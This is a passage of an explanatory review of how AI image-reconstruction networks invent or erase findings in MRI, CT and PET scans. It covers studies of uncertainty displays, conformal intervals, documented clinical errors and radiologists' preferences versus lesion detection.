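Song and colleagues use a judge that compares the output with the low-resolution input instead of with the true photograph. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, on human rankings from a collection of 4,699 sets of four images. The model lists the faults it finds, then gives a score. It examines the whole image and selected objects separately, because versions of the same photograph often differ only in small areas.

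This judge predicted human preferences about as well as another person could. It agreed with annotators 85.0% of the time on test images from generators it had seen in training. When half the images in each set came from other sources, including generators it had never seen, it agreed with them 80.2% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 81.8% of the time. PSNR agreed with the annotators only 41.8% of the time.

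The full reward also included LPIPS and a no-reference quality score. Tuning with it raised the generator's SSIM on real camera photographs from 0.674 to 0.710 and its PSNR from 24.42 to 24.68. Fifteen volunteers compared outputs from several generators on 20 images. The tuned generator won 72.7% of its comparisons, and the untuned one won 60.2% of its own. The volunteers saw the low-resolution input but not the true photograph.

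The judge and LPIPS appear to prevent different errors. Details drifted away from the true photograph when LPIPS was removed. Removing the judge changed scores against the true photograph little, but Song and colleagues saw twisted structures and nonsensical objects. The drift is expected given the null space, because a judge without the true photograph can't determine which of two sensible objects was really there.

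Both methods were tested on everyday photographs, and their rewards may not transfer to scans. DINO and CLIP might miss a faint nodule. *Hallucination Score* acknowledges that plausible hallucinations may remain after tuning. Song and colleagues' judge weights each region by its area, so if it scored a whole 512 by 512 image and one 64 by 64 crop around a lesion, the crop would contribute only about 1.5% of the final score.

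### Small lesions, rare diseases and missing references

Training for fidelity requires true images or good substitutes. Hospitals can collect fully sampled MRI scans, but matched scans of other kinds are harder to obtain. Reference images can also have defects. Song and colleagues point out that some "true" photographs are degraded, so a generator that matches them too closely learns to reproduce their flaws.

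Even a large medical dataset may lack rare abnormalities, according to *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025). If a finding occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a training set of scans from 1,000 patients contains no examples of it. In that case, the training loss never penalises the program for erasing the finding, however well that loss measures fidelity. Enforcing data consistency can help if the finding leaves a clear trace in the measurement, but not if it lies mostly in the null space.

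A loss can also give too little weight to a lesion that is present in the training data. Suppose that a real PET slice has 1,000 pixels of high uptake, 980 in normal organs and 20 in a small tumour. One generated image shows the organs perfectly but omits the tumour, and its Dice coefficient is 0.99. Another shows the tumour but shifts the edges of the organs, so that 950 of its 1,000 bright pixels are correct, and its Dice coefficient is 0.95. The image without the tumour scores higher, and it could easily score better on SSIM and average error too.

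Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many lesions their generators showed, missed or invented. They list lesion-level analysis and the measurement of uptake as future work. They also left Dice out of their final test, although it was their only measure that directly checked where uptake was high. The lower error is good evidence of closer agreement on average, but it does not show whether the synthetic PET images became safer to read, or whether CT contains enough information to make them so.

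Measuring fidelity in the region that matters is more informative than averaging it over the whole image. *RA-CMF* (Apurba, Selim and Chen, 2026) converts lung CT images from one reconstruction setting to another, using a controller that divides each image into 256 tiles and decides which need more work. The controller's training reward depends mainly on gains in PSNR and SSIM against the target image, with extra terms for sharpness, stability and computing time. PSNR averaged 34.23 over whole images but 31.94 in the tumour region. If both figures use the same brightness range, the squared error was about 70% higher in the tumour region. The input and target were reconstructed from the same scan, so the target is not independent evidence of what was in the patient.

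Apurba and colleagues reported the tumour region separately, but their reward did not depend on finding the tumour. A task-aware loss could, for example, penalise a generator whenever a detection program found a lesion in the true image but not in the output, or the reverse. A 20-pixel tumour could then count for as much as a whole organ. But the generator might learn to draw whatever pattern triggers the detector, so developers would need to test it with a different detector or with human readers.

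No choice of loss can separate patients whose measurements are identical, and nearly identical measurements also lead to errors. Iagaru and colleagues proved that when a program's outputs are realistic and agree with the data, reproducing a detail that the measurements barely capture too accurately in images where it is present causes the program to add it where it is absent. Training on true images would expose this error, but a program that returns one image per measurement would still be wrong about some patients.

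## The case for showing several possible images

A program that returns one image has to draw something even where the data fit several possibilities. If it draws a definite structure, the image looks real, but a reader can't tell the measured parts from the guessed ones. If it averages the possibilities, a reader may take the blur as a sign of missing data, but smooth tissue looks much the same. Some researchers conclude that the program should return several images, or one image with a map of its uncertain regions.

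For the two-pixel star, the program would show both (0,10) and (10,0), and the reader would learn that there is one star in one of two places, which no single image can convey. Cohen and colleagues proved that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty of the errors. This supports the case for showing several images, because a realistic image gives no sign of that uncertainty. They also found that the conflict is more severe for images with more pixels.

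### From repeated samples to an uncertainty map

Running a diffusion model several times on the same measurement produces different images. An uncertainty map shows how much those images vary at each pixel, usually as a standard deviation. In a simple example from *Dual Flow* (2026), a model filled in a missing box in a photograph of a face six times. The six versions differed in fine details such as the eyebrow, and the map was brighter there.

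*Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) found that uncertainty grew as the scanner skipped more of k-space, and that the uncertainty maps correlated well with the actual errors. How strongly they correlated depended on which of two hand-written priors the program used.

Such a map doesn't show how pixels vary together. In samples of the two-pixel star, each pixel is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so the map shows a standard deviation of 5 at both. It would look the same if the pixels varied independently, which would allow two stars or none. Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, that maps of individual pixels convey little about meaning. From a bright patch on the map for a knee scan, a radiologist can see that the pixel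 values are uncertain, but not whether the patch could be a torn ligament.

### Why ten samples can miss a rare finding

Showing the samples themselves would solve that problem if they included the important alternatives, but Cohen, Bahat and colleagues found that they often don't. The researchers hid the eye region of a face and had a diffusion model fill it in. None of the ten samples they displayed had glasses, though 2 of 100 samples did.

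If 2% of samples contain a feature, the chance that ten independent samples all miss it is

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

If a lesion appears in only 2% of the images compatible with a scan, it would take 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A radiologist shown ten samples would usually see ten healthy knees, and an uncertainty map computed from those ten would show no sign of the lesion either.

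Cohen, Bahat and colleagues therefore generated 100 images and chose five that differed as much as possible. In their most successful method, they picked the first image at random, then repeatedly added the image farthest from those already chosen. They measured distance with a neural network's features, so a pair of glasses counted more than a slight change in skin tone. Online participants judged these sets more diverse than five random samples.

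The participants also saw an extra sample, standing in for the true image, and said whether any of the five was very similar to it. They found a match only about 60% of the time, whether the five were random or chosen to be far apart. Five images can therefore miss even a fairly ordinary answer. The participants were judging everyday faces, which is much easier than comparing subtle changes in cartilage.

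### Explorable super-resolution

An earlier method, described in *Explorable Super Resolution* (Bahat and Michaeli, 2019), lets the user ask for a particular alternative. The user sketches a change or imprints a pattern on an enlarged image, and the editing program searches for a natural-looking image that contains the pattern and still shrinks to exactly the original low-resolution picture. The program enforces this match by replacing the part of the image that the data determine, as in the null-space formula.

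Bahat and Michaeli wanted their network to be able to produce a wide range of images, so they left out the usual training losses that compare the output with the true image, which pull outputs towards the average. The variation among 50 outputs for the same photograph was 7.2, compared with 3.6 for a similar network that kept those losses, while the typical pixel error was only slightly higher, at 18.2 compared with 17.5.

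Bahat and Michaeli give the example of a blurred licence plate whose middle digit was a 1. A standard network, ESRGAN, produced something that looked like a 0. When they imprinted each digit in turn, 0, 1 and 8 gave convincing results with only minor flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Tools Making Images Look Better* points out that this could help rule out the other digits without wrongly settling on 0.

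They also tested a low-resolution shoulder X-ray for signs of a torn tendon. A tear typically narrows the gap between two bones to less than 7 millimetres. Forcing the gap to be that narrow produced visible artefacts, so they inferred that a tear was unlikely. That inference is weaker than it looks, because artefacts can appear either because the data rule out a structure or because the network saw few such structures in training.

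Exploring by hand also takes time and skill, as Cohen, Bahat and colleagues note. The user has to know what to look for, so a radiologist who doesn't suspect a tear won't try to imprint one on the image.

### Searching for reconstructions with a different meaning

*Mind the Detail* (Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces semantically diverse reconstruction (SDR), an automated method for accelerated MRI. SDR starts with a finished reconstruction from any program and searches for others that fit the same data but differ in content that matters for diagnosis. An earlier method, described in *Segmentation-guided MRI reconstruction for meaningfully diverse reconstructions* (2024), steered reconstructions towards the smallest and largest plausible outlines of a structure. This gave more reliable bounds than repeated reconstruction.

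SDR first selects boxes where a lesion might be. In the automatic version, part of a detection network called ViTDet proposes the boxes. In the manual version, a doctor draws a box around a suspicious area. The method then makes slightly noisy copies of the original reconstruction and changes each copy *x*ᵢ in small steps:

*x*ᵢ ← DC(P(*x*ᵢ + *η*∇Σ*d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)))

Here *d* measures how much ViTDet's internal features differ between two images inside the boxes, and the sum covers all the other images in the set. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that increases this difference fastest, and *η* is the step size. P pulls the copy back if it has moved too far from the original reconstruction. DC restores the k-space values the scanner recorded, so each copy changes only in the values it didn't record.

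Tiny, meaningless changes to an image can greatly alter the features of an ordinary detection network. Morshuis and colleagues therefore trained ViTDet's core to keep its features stable under small disturbances, so that only a visible change would alter them much. Without this training, SDR did no better than repeated sampling.

They tested SDR on the ten most common types of labelled abnormality in knee scans from fastMRI+, a public dataset. The original reconstructions came from two diffusion methods, DDIP and CSGM, and from E2E-VarNet, a network that normally returns one image. For comparison, they sampled each diffusion method three times and trained E2E-VarNet three times from different random starting points. SDR also produced sets of three, including the original, and took about 3 seconds per image, while diffusion sampling can take several minutes.

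A separate detection network, Faster-RCNN, stood in for radiologists. For all three base methods, recall, the share of real abnormalities found in at least one image of the set, was higher with SDR than with one or three ordinary reconstructions. Mean average precision, which also penalises false alarms, stayed about the same or improved, so the extra detections did not come simply from drawing lesions everywhere.

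However, the way they combined the images makes the precision result less reassuring. They averaged the detector's confidence over the set, so a lesion detected with a confidence of 0.9 in one image and absent from the other two scored 0.3. Mean average precision depends on how detections rank, and false alarms near the bottom of the ranking barely lower it. A radiologist who sees a convincing lesion in one of three images may not discount it in the same way.

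Morshuis and colleagues simulated the doctor's boxes by shifting and resizing boxes around the true abnormalities. This gave the manual version roughly the right location to search, an advantage a real doctor would lack. The automatic version achieved higher recall without this help, which makes its result stronger evidence.

### Error intervals with a statistical guarantee

Neither a set of samples nor an SDR search guarantees that the truth lies within the range shown. *QUTCC* (2025) notes that methods offering several candidate images lack statistical guarantees unless they add conformal prediction. This technique measures how often a program's stated ranges miss the correct answer in cases where it is known, then widens the ranges until they miss rarely enough.

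Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, adapted it to MRI and microscopy. A network first predicts a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The developers then multiply the distances between the prediction and its limits by a factor *λ*. They use the smallest *λ* for which

average share of pixels missed + √(ln(1/*δ*)/2*n*) ≤ *α*

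Here *n* is the number of calibration images, *α* is the largest acceptable share of true pixel values outside their intervals, and *δ* is the accepted risk that an unlucky calibration set makes the guarantee fail. The square root is a safety margin for having only *n* images.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 calibration images and sets *α* and *δ* to 0.1. The margin is 0.034, so the intervals may miss at most 6.6% of the pixels in the calibration images. If they miss 12% at *λ* = 1, 8% at 1.5 and 6.5% at 1.7, the hospital uses 1.7. For a pixel with a predicted brightness of 50, an original interval of 46 to 56 then widens to 43.2 to 60.2. With 90% confidence in the calibration, intervals for new images will miss at most 10% of pixels on average.

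Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, found that this correction can be large. Their network's original intervals for brain scans had to be 31% wider at twofold acceleration and 87% wider at tenfold. At fourfold acceleration, the correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.91 for brains and 0.80 for knees. Part of this correlation may reflect brightness, because the network scales each interval to the pixel's brightness. The dark background therefore gets narrow intervals, and its errors are probably small too.

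The guarantee is an average over pixels, so it gives little assurance about a small lesion. In a 256 by 256 image, 10% of the pixels is about 6,550, more than 100 times the size of a 60-pixel lesion. Every pixel of the lesion could fall outside its interval without breaking the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that intervals can meet the requirement while consistently failing on the hardest pixels, and they check for this separately.

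The guarantee also applies only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration set. Suppose the intervals miss 5% of pixels in most patients but 60% in patients with metal implants. If 5% of the calibration patients have implants, the average is 7.75%, which is within the limit. At a clinic where 30% of patients have implants, the average is 21.5%, and the guarantee no longer holds. A new scanner or a disease missing from the calibration set could also invalidate it. Even when the populations match, the guarantee doesn't cover patients with implants as a group.

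*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that pixel intervals don't directly measure how errors affect tasks such as classification. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead calculates an interval for the result of the task. If a program estimates the probability of a tear, the interval should contain the estimate it would have made from the true image. The interval doesn't account for the program's mistakes, so a poor tear detector could have a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

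### When all the images share an error

Close agreement among images doesn't prove that they are right. Suppose a brain structure has a volume of 4.0 millilitres, but in images reconstructed by ten networks it measures between 3.69 and 3.71. The spread is tiny, yet the structure is more than 7% too small in every image. Networks trained on the same scans can easily share such an error, because the spread depends on what the networks have learned as well as on what the measurement doesn't determine.

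In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?*, Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of each of five types of network and compared the volumes of brain structures in the reconstructions with those in full scans of presumably healthy people. The two types with the best SSIM and PSNR varied less than the others but had larger systematic errors in volume. Maps of pixel variation did not reveal the distortions in shape.

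SDR reduces the dependence on a model's estimate of what is likely, but it doesn't directly measure how probable its alternatives are. If one of three images shows a tear, a reader might think the chance of a tear is one in three, even if it is really one in fifty. When Morshuis and colleagues tried the search without boxes, patterns could appear across the whole image.

### What a radiologist would do with the alternatives

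The main practical objection to showing several images, raised in the published peer reviews of *Mind the Detail*, is that a radiologist has no way to tell which is correct if one shows a lesion and another doesn't. One reviewer argued that hospitals should scan more slowly if fast scans leave such doubts. Radiologists would also have more to read, since three versions of a 30-slice knee scan make 90 images. Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, observe that clinics prefer consistent, repeatable outputs.

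Morshuis and colleagues replied that the radiologist need not choose between the images. Disagreement between them can be a reason to collect more data, perhaps while the patient is still in the scanner. In the published version of *Mind the Detail*, they suggest that the system could eventually decide automatically whether to do so. Using the images this way is more convincing than asking a doctor to pick the true one, because a further measurement can settle the question. It would also let simple cases finish early, unlike scanning everyone more slowly.

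Such a warning would also help with synthetic images that are only sometimes good enough. Joshi and colleagues had four breast radiologists assess 40 MRI cases in which a program had predicted the effect of a contrast agent. In 70% of cases, the synthetic images gave enough information to support the same management decisions as real contrast scans. A doctor without the real scan would need some way to recognise the other 30%. Few studies have tested how clinicians respond to displays of uncertainty.

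Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues studied experienced radiation oncologists correcting a program's outlines on prostate scans (*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*). With an uncertainty map, the doctors worked faster and were less likely to edit regions marked as certain. So an uncertainty display can save time, at least for outlining, but doctors who check the "certain" regions less would also be less likely to catch the kind of shared error that Trautmann and colleagues found.

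Morshuis and colleagues used a detection program in place of radiologists, and they say a key next step is to observe how radiologists work with diverse reconstructions. A useful trial would give some radiologists one reconstruction and others a set of three, then compare missed lesions, false alarms, reading time and requests for further scans.

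## Documented false and missing findings in radiology

Most documented false findings in computed scans had causes unrelated to human preference. Some programs had learned to match the look of real images, and some had trained on an unrepresentative mix of patients. Others had too few measurements or received scans unlike their training data. Several cases combined two of these causes. Plausible-looking errors therefore occur even without tuning for appeal, but these cases can't show whether such tuning would make the errors more common.

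### How a training set can add or remove tumours

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to translate one kind of brain MRI scan, called FLAIR, into another, called T1-weighted. A network removed tumours from the scans when none of its T1 training images showed a tumour, and added tumours to scans of healthy brains when all of them did.

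These networks were CycleGANs, a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real T1 images and translations and estimates the probability *D* that each one is real. Training adjusts the translator to reduce

Loss = −E[log *D*(*f*(*a*))]

where *a* is a FLAIR image, *f*(*a*) is its translation and E is the average over many images. The loss falls as the translations become harder to distinguish from real T1 images. Nothing in it compares a translation with the same patient's real T1 scan.

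Suppose that half of the FLAIR images show a tumour, but 10% of the real T1 images do. Among 100 real T1 images and 100 translations that preserve every tumour, 60 images show a tumour, and 10 of those are real. The discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a tumour image is real is therefore *D* = 10/60, or 0.17. For an image without a tumour, it is 90/140, or 0.64.

The translator's loss is then 1.79 on each tumour image and 0.44 on each healthy one, so erasing tumours lowers the average loss. This stops being true when 10% of the translations show a tumour, because *D* is then ½ for both kinds of image. By that point, the translator has erased four out of five tumours. If 90% of the real T1 images showed tumours instead, the same process would add tumours to four out of five images of healthy brains.

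CycleGAN has a safeguard against erasing tumours, but it can fail. A second network translates the output back into a FLAIR image, and training penalises any difference from the original. This should discourage the first network from erasing a tumour, because the second would struggle to restore it. But Cohen, Luck and Honari point out that the translated image can carry encoded information that lets the second network restore a tumour that is no longer visible.

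One study compared CycleGAN with two other methods, using training sets drawn from 1,400 slices of synthetic brain scans. One was a conditional GAN trained on matched pairs of scans, whose discriminator also received the FLAIR image. The other had no discriminator and minimised the average absolute pixel error (L1 loss). Each method was trained on 11 mixes, from 0% to 100% tumour images, which gave 33 models. A classifier then checked for tumours in the models' translations of 300 new slices, 53% of which contained a tumour in the original scan.

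With CycleGAN, the share of translations classified as showing a tumour rose with the share of tumour images in the T1 training set. The conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, but its pixel error changed with the training mix. L1 loss was affected least and failed mainly when the training set had no tumours, which made tumours an unfamiliar input. Training only on tumour images did little harm, probably because those images also contain healthy tissue.

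The GAN errors therefore came from training for realism on an unbalanced dataset, without any human preferences. Cohen, Luck and Honari call their opening example a caricature, and few developers would deliberately train on 0% or 100% tumour images. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so some of the apparent changes were classification errors. But tumours visibly shrank or grew in some translations that it classified correctly. The researchers advise doctors not to interpret such translations directly, but don't object to using them as training data for other programs.

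A second example of realism training comes from CT. FDA scientists shrank a scan by a factor of four, then enlarged it with *SRGAN*, another network trained against a discriminator. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, the network turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a structure resembling plaque. Neither error was clear until the scientists compared the output with the original scan. Shrinking the scan had also removed a lot of data, so this example doesn't show how much realism training contributed to the errors.

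### False vessels and folds in the fastMRI challenge

Programs trained to match the true image can invent structures too. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, describe a competition to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organisers used SSIM to compare the entries with the full scans and choose three finalists in each of three tracks. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists by how well their images showed disease, with the full scans as a reference.

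The radiologists noticed hallucinations in all three tracks. At fourfold acceleration, one program drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the magnetic field. At eightfold, another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and blurred the edges of a tumour-like mass. In the third track, programs trained only on Siemens scans reconstructed scans from GE and Philips machines, and one of them drew a false fold or large vessel. Some programs also made an abnormality look like a normal fold or vessel. That error may be the hardest to catch, since a reader has little reason to re-examine anatomy that looks normal.

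The most likely causes of these errors are too little data at eightfold acceleration and unfamiliar input in the third track. Neither realism training nor preference tuning can explain them, because all the finalists trained on SSIM or a mixture of SSIM and absolute error, and the radiologists' rankings were used only to decide the winners after training. Most of the leading programs also included a step that brought the image closer to the measured data. False structures can therefore appear even when a program is trained for similarity to the true image and uses the raw data.

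The hallucinated images had high SSIM scores, so the score was a poor guide to whether a particular image contained a false vessel. SSIM was still useful for judging which program was better overall, since the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank in 16 of the 18 cases that the radiologists ranked.

Muckley and colleagues did not count the hallucinations, so the challenge gives no error rate. They also simulated the fast scans by discarding data from full ones, which may not reproduce every feature of a real fast scan. The clearest pattern is that the images were worse at higher acceleration. Several radiologists said none of the images they saw at eightfold acceleration would be acceptable, whereas the fourfold images were often hard to tell apart in how well they showed disease. In the previous year's challenge, on knees, every entry had begun to miss abnormalities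 at eightfold.

*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* also links greater acceleration to a higher risk of hallucination. It describes how excessive smoothing can make tissue in the middle of the prostate resemble the "charcoal sign", a smudged dark area that suggests cancer, and can make a subtle finding near the edge of the gland disappear.

Networks can also fail on scans much like those they trained on. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for tiny changes to fastMRI data that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of the image. A plain Fourier transform of the original and altered brain data gave nearly identical images, with an average PSNR of about 60 decibels between them. When U-Net, a widely used network, reconstructed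 both versions, the PSNR between the results was only 26 decibels. The results from another network, E2E-VarNet, differed less, with a PSNR of about 42 decibels.

Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily trigger hallucinations. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because it used a computer search for the most damaging change, and such a search will find cases that random noise would almost never produce. The experiment shows that the networks are fragile, but not how often they fail. They also reproduce a published knee scan in which a reconstruction had removed the signs of a torn meniscus, a clinically important finding.

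### A false cartilage injury from a commercial product

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes an error in an MRI scan at a hospital in Bern. The patient, a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip, had the scan after an injection of contrast agent into the joint. The radiologists took a conventional series of images in 3 minutes 3 seconds and an accelerated series in 2 minutes 3 seconds. Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens neural-network product, reconstructed the accelerated series.

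The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated ones appeared to show cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the thigh bone. The false findings continued through at least 11 consecutive images. Readers often treat a structure that persists across neighbouring slices as more likely to be real, so this error would have been unusually convincing.

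Too little measured data is the most likely cause, but the two scans differed in several ways. The accelerated scan measured each signal once instead of twice, and its pixels had about a quarter of the area, so each pixel contained less signal and the network had more noise to remove. Bosbach and colleagues don't report reconstructing the accelerated data without the network, which would have helped isolate the network's effect. They treated the conventional scan as the truth and don't mention checking the findings surgically, so there is a small chance that the finer scan revealed damage that the coarser one missed.

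They also had no access to the product's training data, so nobody outside Siemens can tell whether it overrepresented damaged cartilage. The case report doesn't say whether Siemens trained the product for realism or on human preferences.

A larger hip study shows why it's hard to find more such cases. In *Deep learning-based acceleration of high-resolution compressed sense MR imaging of the hip*, both readers noted slightly more cartilage lesions with neural-network reconstruction than with the conventional method, though the total did not differ significantly. The study presents this as better depiction of cartilage. That may well be right, but some of the additional lesions could be false, and comparing totals can't distinguish them from real ones.

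### False lesions in nuclear medicine

In *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI errors in nuclear medicine, which includes PET and a related tracer technique, single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT). They define a hallucination narrowly, as an AI-generated abnormality or artefact that looks realistic but is false when compared with a reference scan. This definition excludes erased lesions and uniform errors in brightness.

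They chose the narrower term because most programs in this field turn a poor image into a better one, and the deceptive errors they found were usually small additions. The term makes studies easier to compare, but it shouldn't be the only measure of safety, because an erased lesion can harm a patient with cancer as much as an invented one.

Xia and colleagues describe a program that removed noise from PET scans but created false lesions. Another estimated attenuation correction, the adjustment for radiation that the body absorbs before it reaches the detector, and produced a false abnormality in the brain. A third translated MRI into PET and showed falsely high glucose uptake in a brain region that doctors examine for Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's usually lowers uptake there, so a false increase could hide it. Their examples also include SPECT scans with "false negative perfusion". If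 that means the program filled in a real defect in blood flow, the example doesn't fit their definition.

In one comparison, they ran two noise-removal programs on the same PET data. Med-DDPM, a diffusion model, produced clearer anatomy and better-looking images than a U-Net, but it also added more false content. This agrees with the theory that increasing realism reduces accuracy. However, it's a displayed example rather than a count over many patients, and nothing suggests that either program was trained on readers' preferences.

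Xia and colleagues attribute hallucinations to several causes:

- **Mismatched data.** A program trained on many patients with liver lesions may add them to healthy livers, and one trained mostly on healthy people may mishandle a rare disease.
- **Ambiguous measurements.** Noise and missing information leave several plausible images.
- **Poor inputs.** Small disturbances in a scan, or a badly worded text prompt, can mislead a program.
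- **Underdetermined training.** Many different networks can fit the training data equally well and still disagree about a new patient.
- **Weak feature extraction.** A network may fail to pick up the details that distinguish disease from normal tissue.

As evidence for the first cause, they cite a PET program trained on data from three institutions, which produced fewer false features than one trained at a single institution. They don't estimate how much each cause contributes.

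Human preference isn't on the list. The paper even suggests expert feedback as a remedy, with specialists choosing the most plausible of several candidate solutions. But it acknowledges elsewhere that realistic hallucinations can mislead even experts when they have no reference image.

### Translations that have no unique answer

Some image translation programs would make mistakes even with perfect training. *Hallucinations in medical devices* uses the example of generating a CT scan from a PET scan. Suppose two patients have identical PET scans, but one has an old, calcified lung nodule that takes up no tracer. A real CT scan would show the nodule. A program that receives only the PET scan has the same input for both patients, so if it returns the same image for both, that image must be wrong for one of them.

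More training data wouldn't solve this. The FDA scientists conclude that developers must expect hallucinations in problems of this kind, and they advise against using generative models for these problems. The same reasoning applies to PET images generated from CT.

This is an extreme form of the ambiguity in accelerated MRI. A longer MRI scan would reduce that ambiguity, but a longer PET scan still wouldn't measure the calcium in a nodule. The paper distinguishes this from a second problem, in which the input contains the needed information but the training set lacks the disease, as when Cohen, Luck and Honari trained without tumour images. Better training data can help with the second problem.

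The argument is sound, but it doesn't make every such translation useless. A generated CT image could be wrong about a nodule and still be accurate enough for estimating how much radiation the chest absorbs. The paper distinguishes impactful hallucinations, which harm performance on the task, from benign ones, which don't. It also warns that a benign error can become impactful if someone later uses the stored image for another decision. A translation approved for one purpose would therefore need a clear label so that doctors don't use it as an ordinary scan.

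### How often it happens in clinics

Nobody knows how often these errors reach patients. The evidence consists mainly of laboratory tests, selected examples and the single hip case. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, a systematic review, found no prospective study showing that reconstruction from raw data affected patient outcomes.

Some clinical series are reassuring. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* found no clear case of hidden disease in routine brain and spine scans, although it found a banding artefact only in the neural-network images. *Evaluation of T2W FLAIR MR image quality using artificial intelligence image reconstruction* reported no extra abnormalities and no perceived loss of diagnostic information in children's brain scans. These results suggest that obvious failures are uncommon at the settings hospitals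 chose.

Small series can't rule out rare errors. Finding none in 50 scans is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%. If the rate were one in 1,000, a study of 500 scans would have about a 61% chance of finding none, while a hospital that performs 20,000 such scans a year would produce about 20 errors.

Routine reporting is unlikely to fill the gap. Manufacturers in the United States must monitor adverse events, as Delfino and colleagues note, but someone has to recognise an error before reporting it. The doctors in Bern could recognise the error because their patient had both a fast and a conventional scan, but a clinic that adopts fast scanning to save time will normally skip the conventional one.

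An undetected false finding leaves no record of an imaging error, because the radiologist's report correctly describes what the image shows and anyone who checks the stored image later will see the same structure. If further tests find nothing, the doctor may conclude that the finding was an ordinary false alarm or that the problem has healed. If the program erased a lesion, the disease may surface months later and appear to be new. The raw measurements could sometimes expose the error, but only if the hospital has kept them and the false structure is inconsistent with them.

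How these products reach the market adds to the uncertainty. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices enter the American market with a very general approved use, supported by laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to show how well doctors can find a particular disease in the images. Hospitals could estimate the error rate by taking both a fast and a conventional scan of a random sample of patients. Some radiologists quoted in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* already prefer to keep a few conventional sequences alongside the fast ones, which would let them compare the two.

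## Whether the scans radiologists prefer help them find disease

Several research groups have taken paired CT scans of this kind, one at the usual radiation dose and one at a lower dose. Some also asked radiologists to rate the images, so the radiologists' preferences can be compared with how much disease they found. Radiologists sometimes found less disease in the preferred image when it came from a much lower dose. When two programs processed the same scan, radiologists usually found about as much disease in the preferred image as in the other, and occasionally more.

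### Better ratings, fewer small lesions

For *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) scanned 51 people whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. Each person had a standard-dose scan and one with 65% less radiation during the same breath hold. The researchers reconstructed the standard-dose images with filtered back projection, the older method, and the low-dose images with a neural network.

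Delfino and colleagues report that three radiologists rated low-dose AI images higher than standard-dose images, with average scores of 3.6 and 3.4 out of 5. Metastases also stood out more from the liver relative to the noise in the low-dose images. Yet the radiologists found only 47 of the 65 lesions that were 0.5 cm or smaller (72%) in those images, compared with 63 (97%) in the standard-dose images. They also characterised fewer lesions correctly, 108 of 161 compared with 129.

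Jensen and colleagues found a difference in detection only for these very small lesions. According to the totals Delfino and colleagues quote, radiologists found 136 of the 161 lesions at the reduced dose and 159 at the standard dose. If both papers count detections the same way, the radiologists also missed seven of the 96 larger lesions at the reduced dose and none at the standard dose.

The radiologists rated the low-dose images higher overall but were less confident about lesions in them. Their confidence in particular findings therefore matched their performance better than their overall ratings did.

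The study compared low-dose AI images only with standard-dose conventional ones, so it can't show whether the neural network caused the missed lesions. The network may have smoothed the lesions away, or the low-dose scan may have recorded them too poorly for any method to show them.

An older study from the same group suggests that the lower dose caused most of the loss in detection. In *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019), 52 adults had a standard-dose scan and one with 54% less radiation, which the researchers processed with iterative reconstruction instead of a neural network. Three radiologists found 97% of 260 lesions at the standard dose and 82% at the reduced dose. That 15-point loss is close to the 14-point loss in the later study.

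The ratings differed, though. In the 2019 study, radiologists rated the standard-dose images higher, so their ratings fell along with their performance. In the 2022 study, radiologists preferred the images in which they found less disease. The two studies used different patients and doses, and the older one changed the reconstruction method as well as the dose. Still, the simplest explanation is that the lower dose hid lesions in both studies and the neural network made the resulting images look better.

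### Separating the dose from the software

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025) supplies the missing combinations. Its researchers scanned 44 patients at three doses and reconstructed every scan with both an iterative method and a neural network. Two radiologists, who didn't know the dose or the method, searched for 348 lesions no larger than 2 cm. The table gives the noise in the liver and the number of lesions that at least one of them found:

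| Dose | Noise, iterative | Noise, AI | Lesions found, iterative | Lesions found, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.2 | 7.0 | 289 (83%) | 289 (83%) |
| 54% of standard | 13.5 | 8.1 | 222 (64%) | 227 (65%) |
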